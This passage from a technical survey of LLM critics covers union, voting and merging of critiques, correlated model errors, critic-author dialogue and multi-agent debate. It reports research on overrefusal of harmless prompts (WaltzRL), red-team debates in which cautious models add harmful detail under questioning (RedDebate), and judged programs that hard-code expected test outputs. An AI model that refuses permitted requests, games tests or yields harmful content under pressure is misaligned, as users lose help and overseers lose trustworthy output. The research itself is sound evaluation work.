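3. **Compare capability at a similar false-alarm rate.** If one critic is much stricter, change the instructions or the severity threshold before comparing. Then let the author revise with each critic's comments and count the flaws that remain, because an accurate verdict can still come with useless advice.
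4. **Look for difference among the best candidates.** Check which critic finds flaws that the strongest one misses. A mixed pair has to beat two reviews by the strongest critic, not just two reviews by the author model.
5. **Use cost to decide between close results.** Count tokens, failed calls and the time people spend on false complaints. The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was small enough for price to decide, but Song recorded token counts only for the Gemini critics, so the published data can't show which pair was cheaper.

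A weak outside critic is the hardest choice to justify. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher as a critic than Claude did when reviewing its own work, and it added the risk of rejecting unfamiliar facts. A weak critic makes sense mainly for flaws visible in the text, such as a missing keyword, and only if it costs much less than another review by the author model.

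## Collecting several critiques and combining them

Even a good critic misses flaws on any one reading. In Song's experiment, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, more than either found alone. A system that collects several critiques needs a way to make them differ and a rule for handling complaints that only some critics make.

### Making the critiques differ

The simplest way to get varied critiques is to raise the temperature. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely word, so running the same prompt again mostly gives the same answer. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) reports that predictions at a low temperature were nearly deterministic, and that taking the median of several gave no advantage. Dong's Anthropic critic also produced eight nearly identical readings.

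A developer can also give each critic a different clause or role. Constitutional AI drew a clause at random for each round. Song tried roles in a small security audit of two C libraries, with three models each reviewing the code as an attacker, as a defender and as a system architect. Reviews by the same model in different roles shared 23% of their complaints on average, and reviews by different models in the same role shared 15%. Changing the role produced plenty of variety and changing the model produced more, but nobody checked whether the extra complaints were correct.

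There are four common ways to combine critiques. A union keeps every complaint any critic makes, and a vote keeps only those that enough critics make. A judge model can reject the weak complaints, or another model call can rewrite all the critiques as one.

Voting on written complaints takes more work than voting on a yes-or-no verdict, because critics can word the same complaint differently. "The deadline has no source" and "no federal law sets this limit" are both about the same sentence in the landlord letter, but a program that compares the words may count them as two complaints with one vote each.

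### What a union and a vote do to the numbers

Let p be the chance that one critic reports a particular real flaw, and q the chance that it makes a particular false complaint. Suppose for now that the critics' mistakes are unrelated. One critic misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, so k critics all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. This gives the two formulas for a union:

- real flaw found: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
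- false complaint kept: 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With three critics and a rule that two must agree, a flaw survives if exactly two report it, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

- real flaw found: 3p²(1 − p) + p³
- false complaint kept: 3q²(1 − q) + q³

The table uses p = 0.4 and q = 0.2.

| Rule | Real flaw found | False complaint kept |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Union of three | 0.78 | 0.49 |
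| Two votes of three | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Three votes of three | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The vote finds fewer real flaws than a single critic when p, a critic's chance of catching a flaw, is below one half. Subtracting p from the vote formula leaves p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is negative in that range. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so if one critic usually misses a flaw, a majority vote of three critics will miss it more often.

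Whether the union or the vote works better depends on how many false complaints critics are likely to make about the draft. Suppose a letter has three real flaws and three harmless features that critics might object to. On average, one critic reports 1.2 of the real flaws and 0.6 of the harmless features, the union reports 2.35 and 1.46, and the vote reports 1.06 and 0.31. F1 calculated from these averages is 50% for one critic, 69% for the union and 48% for the vote.

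The ranking changes if the letter has the same three harmless features but no real flaws. The chance of at least one false complaint is then 49% with one critic, 87% with the union and 28% with the vote. A pipeline that revises after any complaint would therefore rewrite most of its good letters under the union rule.

Real critics can have values of p and q far from those in the example. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed the same 2,180 pieces of code, all written by those ten models. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one by the same model. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, so their p was between 0.05 and 0.23. Three strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, so their q was between 0.41 and 0.58. No reviewer's p and q differed by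 more than 0.15.

The formulas suggest using a union for critics that rarely object and a vote for critics that object too readily, provided that their mistakes are independent. A lenient critic with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05 has a gap of 0.15. A union of three such critics widens the gap to 0.35, while a vote narrows it to 0.10. A strict critic with p = 0.60 and q = 0.45 has the same gap, but with three of these the union narrows it to 0.10 and the vote widens it to 0.22.

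### Flaws that every copy misses

Copies of one model usually make related mistakes. Suppose that 40% of real flaws are invisible to every copy, and that a single critic still finds 40% of all flaws, which is two thirds of the visible ones. Three copies together then find 0.6 × (1 − (1/3)³) = 0.58 of all flaws, well below the 0.78 in the table, and adding more copies can't raise the figure above 0.60.

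Voting does better under this assumption than in the table. Each visible flaw now has a better than even chance of being reported, so requiring two votes of three finds 0.44 of all flaws, slightly more than one critic finds. Voting therefore won't necessarily lose real flaws when the average detection rate is below one half, because the average may mix flaws that critics nearly always catch with others they never catch.

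In the landlord letter, for example, suppose a critic catches the condescending last line (C) 90% of the time, the unlawful threat (A) 30% of the time, and the invented ten-day deadline (B) never, because the model treats the deadline as real. The average catch rate is again 40%.

| Flaw | One critic | Union of three copies | Two votes of three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: threat | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
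| B: invented deadline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C: condescending line | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The union more than doubles the chance of catching the threat, and the vote reduces that chance. Neither rule helps with the deadline. To catch that, at least one critic needs better knowledge of housing law or a clause that asks for a source.

If only one of three critics can catch an error in the deadline, a two-of-three vote discards its complaint. The same happens when a developer gives each critic its own clause to check and then counts votes, since only one critic is looking for each flaw. When critics have different jobs, the developer needs to keep all their complaints or have a judge examine each one.

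Copies of a model can also make the same false complaint, such as claiming that a real law doesn't exist when it is too recent to be in their training data. They would then all vote for the false complaint.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies should reduce this problem, but it doesn't remove it. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

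On the second leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the first, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection.

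Kim and colleagues then tested what predicts agreement between models. On the second leaderboard, agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same developer. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points when one model in the pair was one standard deviation more accurate. Replacing a weak critic with a strong one should raise p, but the new critic may also miss more of the same flaws as the other strong critics.

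They also found that when a model graded other models using its own answers as the answer key, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was often greater for models from the same company as the grader.

Multiple-choice answers are only a stand-in for critiques, because two critics can both overlook a flaw without stating the same falsehood. Song's planted errors are closer to the task of finding flaws. By the union formula, the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews together should have found about 96 of the 150 errors, but they found 11 fewer.

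*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement in forecasting. Across 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. This makes the result weaker evidence than Kim and colleagues' about what the models have in common.

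A formula in *Think More or Read More?* (2026) shows how much correlation costs. It was written for agents that answer questions, but it applies equally to critics that vote on a verdict. If n votes come in equal shares from m models, they are worth only this many independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + r(n/m − 1) + s(n − n/m))

If two votes by the same model have correlation r = 0.5 and two votes by different models have correlation s = 0.3 (both invented values), ten votes from one model are worth 1.8 independent votes. More votes from that model can never raise the total above 1/r = 2. Five votes from each of two models are worth 2.2 independent votes, and one vote from each of ten models is worth 2.7. Mixing models helps, but with correlations this high, most of the ten calls add little either way.

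### Letting a model filter and merge

Taking the union of the critiques keeps too many false complaints, and voting loses flaws that only one critic noticed. A model that reads all the critiques could in principle avoid both problems by judging each complaint on its merits.

The clearest evidence that combining critiques can work comes from code review. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 real proposed changes to open-source Python projects and listed the problems that programmers had fixed because human reviewers raised them. They ran the same review tool several times on each change, then gave all the reports to a model in one extra call and told it to keep the valid points and discard the rest.

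A single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 13.9% and an F1 of 15.3%. With ten reviews and a merging call, recall rose to 30.4% and F1 to 21.9%. The merged figures imply a precision of about 17.1%, almost the same as the 16.9% of a single review. The merged report found more than twice as many real problems without a larger share of false ones, whereas a plain union of the ten reviews would probably have included a larger share.

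The gain is still far smaller than it would be if the reviews missed problems independently. Ten independent reviews, each with a recall of 13.9%, would together find 78% of the problems. The merging call probably discarded some real problems, and some human reviewers' requests were matters of taste that a model might never raise. But Zeng and colleagues also found large random differences between runs, and all five runs of one model caught only 27 of the same problems.

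Merging several reviews made a cheap model competitive with an expensive one. Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.5% and cost about $0.0037 per change, while one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.4% and cost about $0.0059. Five merged reviews by Pro scored highest, at 23.8%.

Merging also appears in the preparation of training data. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, describe a pipeline called MultiCritique:

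1. **Criticise.** GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B each criticise the same answer without seeing one another's comments. Each point gives the location of a flaw, a description, a suggested change, the criterion it breaks and its severity.
2. **Filter.** GPT-4 reads all the critiques and sorts every point into one of seven quality categories.
3. **Merge.** GPT-4 combines the sound points into one critique and corrects or drops the others.

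The critics work separately because a preliminary study found that critiques otherwise influence one another and become less varied. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 32,100 merged critiques and compared it with versions that were each fine-tuned on critiques from only one of the four models.

Training on the merged critiques produced the best critic, but only narrowly. Its agreement with human ratings was 59.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 58.5 for the critic trained on GPT-4's critiques alone. GPT-4 rated the quality of its critiques 5.17 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 5.07. Revisions that used its critiques passed 20.9% of mathematics and programming checks, against 18.4%. Merged critiques had 4.08 points on average and GPT-4's had 4.02, so the pipeline mostly replaced weak points with better ones and added few. It needed four critiques per answer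 instead of one, plus the calls to sort and merge them.

Lan and colleagues also found evidence that a model's judgments of critiques are too noisy to use on their own. They used GPT-4's sorting to label pairs of critiques as better and worse, for later reinforcement learning. To check the labels, they had four small models revise the answer eight times each with both critiques, and kept the pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. Reinforcement learning raised the critic's quality rating from 5.71 to 6.07 with this check and lowered it to 4.84 without it.

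*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-72B to critique mathematical solutions one step at a time. A second call, given the first critique, either checked the step by another method or looked for mistakes in that critique. A third call merged the two critiques into one, following two handwritten examples.

In the final data, the second critique had corrected the first on 1,303 of 27,806 steps, or 4.7%. On steps that were wrong, the share was 13.8%, so the second critique was most useful for catching flaws the first had missed. These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers kept only solutions where the second critique agreed with the human labels on every step. The table therefore can't show how often a second critique introduced an error into a correct first one.

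Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,500 of these merged critiques, which raised its average F1 for locating the first wrong step from 34.1% to 54.1%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 67.1%, and a majority vote over eight critiques from the fully trained model raised it to 70.5%. Voting helped even the untrained model, which was right much less than half the time. The two-of-three formula doesn't apply there because the critic chooses among many possible steps, so the right one can win with a minority of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered.

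### How much a final critic adds to a vote

*RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) separated the contribution of a final critic from that of the vote before it. It used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which the judge must choose the one that is objectively correct. A prompt told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the topic to a beginner and look for gaps in its explanation before choosing. The system collected ten such verdicts, and the same model then read them all with their reasoning and gave a final verdict.

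| Version | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one verdict | 64.6% | – |
| Teaching prompt, one verdict | 74.0% | 9.4 points |
| Teaching prompt, vote of ten | 77.7% | 3.7 points |
| Teaching prompt, ten verdicts and a final critic | 78.6% | 0.9 points |

The prompt and the vote account for 13.1 points, and the final critic adds 0.9, which is three pairs out of 350. In a repeat with three random seeds on 100 pairs, the critic's lead was 0.6 points, no larger than the variation between runs. Morandi defends the critic by saying that it was right on 18 of the 24 pairs where it disagreed with the vote. But winning 18 and losing 6 would be a net gain of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points, and the table shows a gain of only 0.9. Morandi marked critic replies as wrong when a program couldn't read them, but these were 1.4% of replies and would explain only part of the difference.

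The ten verdicts take about 4,800 written tokens, and the final critic adds only about 700. The critic can also combine written critiques, which a vote can't easily do.

The results also show how badly the union formula can fail. If each verdict is right 74% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about once in 700,000 pairs. Morandi sorted the 75 pairs that the full system still got wrong into four groups of roughly equal size. In two of the groups, all ten verdicts made the same mistake. One contained programs that hard-coded the expected test outputs, and the other contained wrong answers that were longer or better formatted. No method of combining the verdicts could have found the right answer for these pairs, which made up more than 35 of the 350.

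### Sixty-four critiques and no gain

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from a far larger number of critiques in *Critique-Coder*. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems, with 20% of the training data devoted to judging whether a given program was correct. This training improved the model's own programming. It solved 59.0% of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, compared with 56.6% for the same model trained only on writing programs.

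The model's judgments were much less useful afterwards. For each problem, the model wrote ten programs and then judged each one 64 times, seeing only the problem and the finished program. The system submitted the program with the most favourable judgments, but these 640 critiques per problem did not improve the score. Giving the model more room to think before its first answer raised the score to 62.0%.

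Ruan and colleagues attribute the failure to missing reasoning, since the model judged a finished program without the working that led to it. Correlated errors are another likely cause. Taking 64 votes removes almost all the randomness from a judgment but not the errors the model makes consistently, so a program with a subtle bug may win because the model consistently misses the bug. The earlier AIME result fits this explanation, since filtering 64 solutions with critiques from the model that wrote them added almost nothing to a majority vote.

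Repeated critiques can help, as DeepCritic's vote of eight did. That test measured the critic's verdicts on benchmark solutions, while Ruan and colleagues asked a model to choose among its own programs. They also had ten programs per problem, and choosing among them makes no difference if all ten are right or all ten are wrong.

### Temperature against model variety

Someone who can make ten model calls could run the best critic ten times at a higher temperature or run several different models. No published study seems to compare these two ways of collecting critiques at equal cost. The closest evidence covers only parts of the question.

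- **Temperature alone.** Morandi tried seven temperatures on 50 pairs. Accuracy was 73.0% at 0, where the ten verdicts were identical, between 77.5% and 78.0% from 0.3 to 0.6, and 75.5% at 1.0. The whole range is worth about two and a half pairs, so it supports a moderate temperature only weakly.
- **Temperature and models together.** *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) pooled ten combinations of model and temperature for open-ended writing. With the total number of outputs fixed, the mixture covered more of the range of human answers than the average single combination did. The comparison was with the average rather than the best, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two settings.
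- **Mixed models against the best one.** *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) ran the same voting procedure with several models and with only the strongest of them, and credits the gain to the mixture. This concerned answers to problems and not critiques.
- **Agreement on severity.** Lan and colleagues measured how consistently models rated the severity of flaws. Repeated runs of one model agreed at 0.86 and the four different models at 0.78. Changing the model produced more variety than sampling again, though only slightly more.

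Song's two-review comparison held the number of calls equal but didn't vary the temperature. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix the similarity among one model's outputs, and their own results show that switching models only partly fixes it.

A developer can start by sampling several critiques from the strongest critic at a moderate temperature, which needs no second supplier, and then compare them with known flaws. If a flaw turns up in one critique out of five, drawing more samples and combining them by union or with a merging call should help. If it never turns up, as with the ten-day deadline, a sixth sample is unlikely to find it, and the money is better spent on a different clause, a different model or a search of the law.

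## Letting critics and authors answer each other

In the previous section, the author never replied to the critics, so when a critic wrongly objected to a sentence, only another critic or a filtering model could catch the mistake. Critic-author dialogue and multi-agent debate both let the author reply. The extra turns require more model calls and can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

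### The critic-author dialogue, turn by turn

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue with an explicit stopping rule. Its system, WaltzRL, is meant to make a chat model refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B act as author and critic.

1. The author answers the user's request.
2. The critic reads the request and the answer. It writes out its reasoning, a yes-or-no label for "unsafe", a yes-or-no label for "overrefusing" (turning down a harmless request), and feedback for the author.
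3. If both labels are "no", the dialogue stops and the user gets the answer.
4. Otherwise the author receives the feedback, without the critic's reasoning or labels, and writes a new answer.
5. The critic reviews the new answer, and the dialogue continues until the critic has no objection or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

A critic that objects too readily will use up every round, and a lenient one will end the dialogue at once.

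The author in this procedure can respond only with another draft. A developer who wants the author to defend a passage has to allow it in the prompt, for example:

> For each complaint, either change the passage or keep it and give your reason. Do not change a passage only because the reviewer objected to it.

The critic's next prompt then has to include the author's reply and let the critic drop a complaint.

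Suppose the landlord letter has already lost its three flaws and now reads:

> Please return my $1,400 deposit. If you do not, I intend to file a claim in small claims court.

The critic wrongly objects that the second sentence is another unlawful threat and should be cut. The author replies that the blackmail statute covers threats to report a violation of federal law, and a claim for the deposit doesn't report one. The critic withdraws the objection, and the letter goes out unchanged, with a useful sentence kept. The exchange took two calls beyond the draft and the critique.

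In a second run the critic makes the same objection, but the author apologises for the threatening tone and deletes the sentence. The critic finds no other problems, so the dialogue stops under the same rule. The tenant gets a letter that asks for the money but gives the landlord no reason to pay it. Both runs end with a satisfied critic, so a developer can't tell them apart by the critic's approval. The recorded reasons are more informative, because only the first author referred to what the law covers.

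### Debate among peers, turn by turn

The debates of Du and colleagues need no written critiques. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, make the criticism explicit:

1. Each agent answers alone, with its reasoning and a confidence score from 1 to 5.
2. A program decides which agents will criticise which.
3. Each critic reads the other agent's answer, reasoning and confidence, then writes a verdict and a justification.
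4. Each agent accepts or rejects every critique it received and revises its answer.
5. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 2 to 4, a majority vote decides.

If every critique takes its own call, n agents that each receive k critiques per round need n + R(nk + n) calls over R rounds. Five agents that each receive two critiques per round need 35 calls over two rounds. They would need 15 if they only read one another's answers and rewrote their own twice.

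The program in step 2 prefers to send critiques from confident agents to unsure agents that gave a different answer. It avoids critics with low confidence, and it also avoids critics that the others have often believed. It keeps an influence score for each agent:

new influence = β × old influence + (1 − β) × share of its critiques that others accepted

With β = 0.5, an agent whose score starts at 0 and whose critiques are all accepted reaches 0.5 after one round and 0.75 after two. It then becomes less likely to be heard again. This limits the damage when a persuasive agent is wrong, but it also reduces the influence of an agent that persuades others because it is usually right. Feng and colleagues report gains of up to 9.0 percentage points over the best debate with a fixed pattern of who criticises whom.

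### Training author and critic together

The dialogue in WaltzRL works without training, but the untrained critic flags too many answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, it flagged 42.6% of the answers, and the system's win rate against a reference model fell from 37.2% to 32.2%. Training reduced the share of flagged answers to 6.7% and the drop in win rate to 0.6 points.

Debate training rewards one side for beating the other, whereas WaltzRL rewards both for the same result. The author earns 1 if a judge model finds its answer neither unsafe nor overrefusing, and 0 otherwise. The critic's reward is:

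α × improvement × label + λ × label + γ × format

Improvement is the author's reward for the next answer minus its reward for the current one. Label is 1 if the critic's two labels match the judge's, format is 1 if a program can read the critic's output, and the Greek letters are weights. Only the critic trains in the first stage, and the author joins it in the second, when λ drops to 0.

The paper describes the improvement term as a penalty for feedback that makes an answer worse, but the formula cancels that penalty. An answer can get worse only if it was good to start with. A critic that asks for changes to a good answer has labelled it wrongly, so label is 0 and the whole term disappears. The second stage therefore doesn't penalize the critic for needless objections.

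The measurements fit this reading. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the critic objected to 29.9% of the answers before the second stage and 43.1% after it, even though the author had improved. The critic's labels there were right 60.6% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the untrained critic. A separate penalty for objecting to good answers might help.

The table gives the average over three sets of attack prompts and two sets of harmless ones.

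| Version | Unsafe answers to attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| With a safety filter that blocks answers | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Author trained alone with the same reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Dialogue without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Correct labels turned into a standard sentence | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training the author alone also produces most of the drop in refusals. The critic mainly improves safety, cutting unsafe answers from 12.2% to 3.7%.

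The version with correct labels tests whether the written critique matters. The author received only a templated message stating whether its answer was unsafe or overrefusing. This defended against attacks better than the untrained dialogue but reduced overrefusal less, even though the untrained critic often mislabelled answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs reasons before it will write something that looks risky.

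All these results used a limit of one round, so at answering time the system produces one critique and an optional revision. The experiments are stronger evidence for training the two models together than for a long dialogue between them.

### RedDebate against self-critique

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, tested longer exchanges on harmful prompts. Three models debate for three rounds in one of three forms:

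- **Peer.** The models answer in parallel, read one another's answers and revise.
- **Devil-angel.** One helper rejects each answer, whether or not it is safe, and another supports it. The model that wrote the answer then reconsiders it.
- **Socratic.** An extra agent asks the models for evidence, examples and clarification.

The table shows the share of answers that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, classified as unsafe. The baseline is self-critique with randomly drawn clauses, as in Constitutional AI. Self-revision is the same loop without clauses. The first group of models was Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the second was Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based DeepSeek-R1 model. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, and CoSafe contains dialogues in which the harm is hidden.

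| Version | HarmBench, group 1 | HarmBench, group 2 | CoSafe, group 1 | CoSafe, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Self-critique with clauses | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Peer debate | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Devil-angel debate | 24.9% | 36.4% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Socratic debate | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
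| Socratic, with stored lessons in the prompt | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Socratic, fine-tuned on the lessons | 14.1% | 12.6% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| Socratic, with lessons turned into filters | 3.6% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

Without stored lessons, self-critique with clauses beat every form of debate on HarmBench, by 20 points or more in the second group. On CoSafe it lost to debate and also did worse than a single answer. The clauses may help when a request is obviously harmful but lead to bad rewrites when the harm is less obvious. The debaters had no clauses, so the experiment compares written rules with conversation. Giving the debaters the same clauses would show whether conversation adds anything to them.

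The ranking changes when models store lessons from earlier debates. After a debate that contains an unsafe answer, a model writes down what went wrong, and later debates use the note. Asad and colleagues say that debate with this memory consistently beats self-critique, but their results are less uniform. Fine-tuning on the lessons gave 12.6% in the second group, against 8.3% for self-critique. Putting the lessons in the prompt gave 15.2% in the first group, against 15.4% for self-critique.

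The main comparison also gives this memory only to the debaters. Self-critique has a fixed list of clauses, while the debaters' notes grow as they meet more harmful prompts. The filters with the lowest error rates reject a matching request before any model answers it, so their low error rates depend little on the conversation that follows. A self-critique system could use the same filters.

Asad and colleagues checked whether debate helps only because it allows more attempts. Five independent answers per prompt from the second group had an average error rate of 42.7% on HarmBench, compared with 28.9% for Socratic debate. But all five answers were unsafe on only 29.7% of the prompts, so a reliable safety filter that picked the best of five would come close to the debate's error rate. The debate's figure averages all three rounds, including the first, so the error rate of its final answers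 was probably somewhat lower than 28.9%.

Debate also made some safe answers unsafe. Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious answers, then added harmful detail as the other agents questioned them. The devil-angel form caused the most changes of this kind. A red team can use these failures to find weaknesses, but a service that shows users the final answer needs a safety check after the debate.

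Stopping once every agent gave a safe answer removed 1,686 of 3,600 responses. It also removed some of the failures the system learned from, and the error rate with lessons in the prompt rose from 16.0% to 17.8%.

### When debate helps with questions that have right answers

For questions with known answers, researchers can count how often debate corrects a wrong answer and how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on six benchmarks, four of which appear below. Token counts are per question. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and OKVQA contains questions about images.

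| Benchmark | One answer | Debate on every question | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Debate only where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6%, 653 tokens | 81.9%, 4,034 tokens | 11.9% | 6.6% | 82.0%, 1,300 tokens |
| MMLU | 86.8%, 764 tokens | 89.5%, 3,348 tokens | 6.9% | 4.2% | 89.2%, 1,010 tokens |
| GSM8K | 71.3%, 618 tokens | 76.4%, 3,446 tokens | 19.1% | 14.0% | 84.8%, 1,025 tokens |
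| OKVQA | 88.3%, 1,945 tokens | 89.8%, 7,803 tokens | 4.9% | 3.4% | 90.3%, 2,601 tokens |

Debate used four to six times as many tokens as one answer. On GSM8K it broke almost three answers for every four it fixed.

The last column is Fan and colleagues' own method. One model writes an answer, argues for a plausible alternative and gives its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from this text, such as hedging words and sentence statistics. A small classifier, trained on two other datasets, then estimates the probability that the answer is either already right or one that debate can't correct. The system starts a debate only if this estimate is below 0.7.

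On GSM8K the system debated about 22% of the questions. These debates corrected the answers to 16.2% of all questions and made correct answers wrong on 2.7%. Debating the rest would have made correct answers wrong on another 11.3%, which is why the system beat full debate by 8.4 points. It worked less well on MMLU, where it skipped about as many useful debates as it started. Wrong answers there often sounded confident, with few signs of doubt in the text.

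The benefit also depends on the model. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives three agents different expert roles and asks them whether an article of the Japanese Civil Code supports a statement. In the consensus version, the agents argue until they agree. In the voting version, they discuss for a fixed number of rounds and then rank the answers. The table compares both versions with a majority vote over three independent answers, with results averaged over three years of questions.

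| Model | Three answers and a vote | Debate until consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

Debate hurt the weakest model, helped the two in the middle and did nothing for the strongest. Nguyen and colleagues recommend consensus for large models and voting for small ones, but 73 to 109 questions per year and two models of each size are too few to firmly support that recommendation.

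Both studies probably overstate how well debate does against a simple vote. Fan and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 by default and Nguyen and colleagues used 0.1, so repeated answers were too similar for voting to help much. In the legal test, voting beat a single answer with a legal reasoning prompt by at most 1.3 points. The debaters' answers varied because the debaters had different roles. A fairer baseline would take a vote over answers sampled at a moderate temperature, or over answers from agents that have the debaters' roles but don't communicate.

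### Where the doubts about debate come from

Tayal and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that current debate methods do not consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies. They base this on *Debate or Vote* (2025) by Choi, Zhu and Li, which compares debate with voting on independent answers and offers a mathematical reason for the weak results. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) by Liu, Chen and colleagues restates and extends the argument.

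The theory treats an agent's belief as a count of evidence for each possible answer. Suppose 6 of an agent's 10 units of evidence favour the right answer, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then reads four answers from agents that are also right 60% of the time, and each answer adds one unit. On average 2.4 of the four favour the right answer, which gives 8.4 units out of 14, or 0.6 again. Reading the others makes the agent more certain but, on average, no more accurate. Its probability of answering correctly is a martingale, meaning that the expected value after an update equals the current value.

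Two things could break the pattern. One is a difference in ability, since an agent that reads better agents should improve and one that reads worse agents should get worse. The other, which Liu and colleagues add to the model, is the agent's own criticism of what it reads:

expected new belief = p + δ / (S + C)

Here p is the current belief in the right answer, S is the evidence the agent already has, and C is the evidence added in the round. δ is how much more the criticism supports the right answer than p would predict. For example, if p is 0.6, the agent has 14 units of evidence and the criticism adds 2 units, 1.6 of which support the right answer, then δ is 1.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, and the belief rises to 0.6 + 0.4/16 = 0.625. If only 0.8 units support the right answer, δ is −0.4 and the belief falls to 0.575, which is less accurate than it would have been with no criticism.

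The gain per round shrinks as S grows. The agents' answers also become more alike, so the final vote contains fewer independent opinions. On three of four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

Liu and colleagues trained models to criticise better. In Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, a model first writes eight answers to a problem. The system picks one answer for each of the two most common results, shows both to the model in random order, and prompts it for a final answer. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, both in the first step and after the comparison.

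They then ran five copies of each model through one round of debate and compared the result with a vote on the first answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, debate lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 54.2% to 53.6%. After self-debate training, it raised the average from 56.7% to 61.6%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain from debate grew from 0.1 to 3.5 points. Training taught the models to use the other answers, which prompting had not done reliably.

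This still doesn't show that debate is the best use of the calls. One round of debate among five agents takes ten calls, twice as many as the vote it is compared with. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 88.2% after debate and 88.4% with a vote over only four answers. Debate may help more on harder problems, but the comparison there is between ten calls and 32.

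### How agents agree on a wrong answer

The legal transcripts show how a group can agree without examining the reasons. One question was whether it is impossible to waive the benefit of a deadline if the waiver harms the other party. The correct answer was no, because the relevant legal article limits the effect of such a waiver but doesn't forbid it. The first agent misread the article and answered yes. The second and third each agreed in a single line, and nobody objected in the next round.

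In another case, all three agents answered correctly in the first round. In the second round, one agent complained that the words "unless the contract provides otherwise" did not appear in the article. The other two repeated the complaint, and the group switched to the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues had told agents to criticise earlier answers, which gives them a reason to find fault even with correct ones. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds.

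More rounds don't help when the agents share a mistake. The debates consistently failed on 17% to 24% of the legal questions, mostly because those questions required law that the prompt did not contain. In the landlord case, three copies of a model that all accept the ten-day federal deadline would confirm it to one another. By the third round, each copy would see several statements supporting the deadline, all from the same faulty source.

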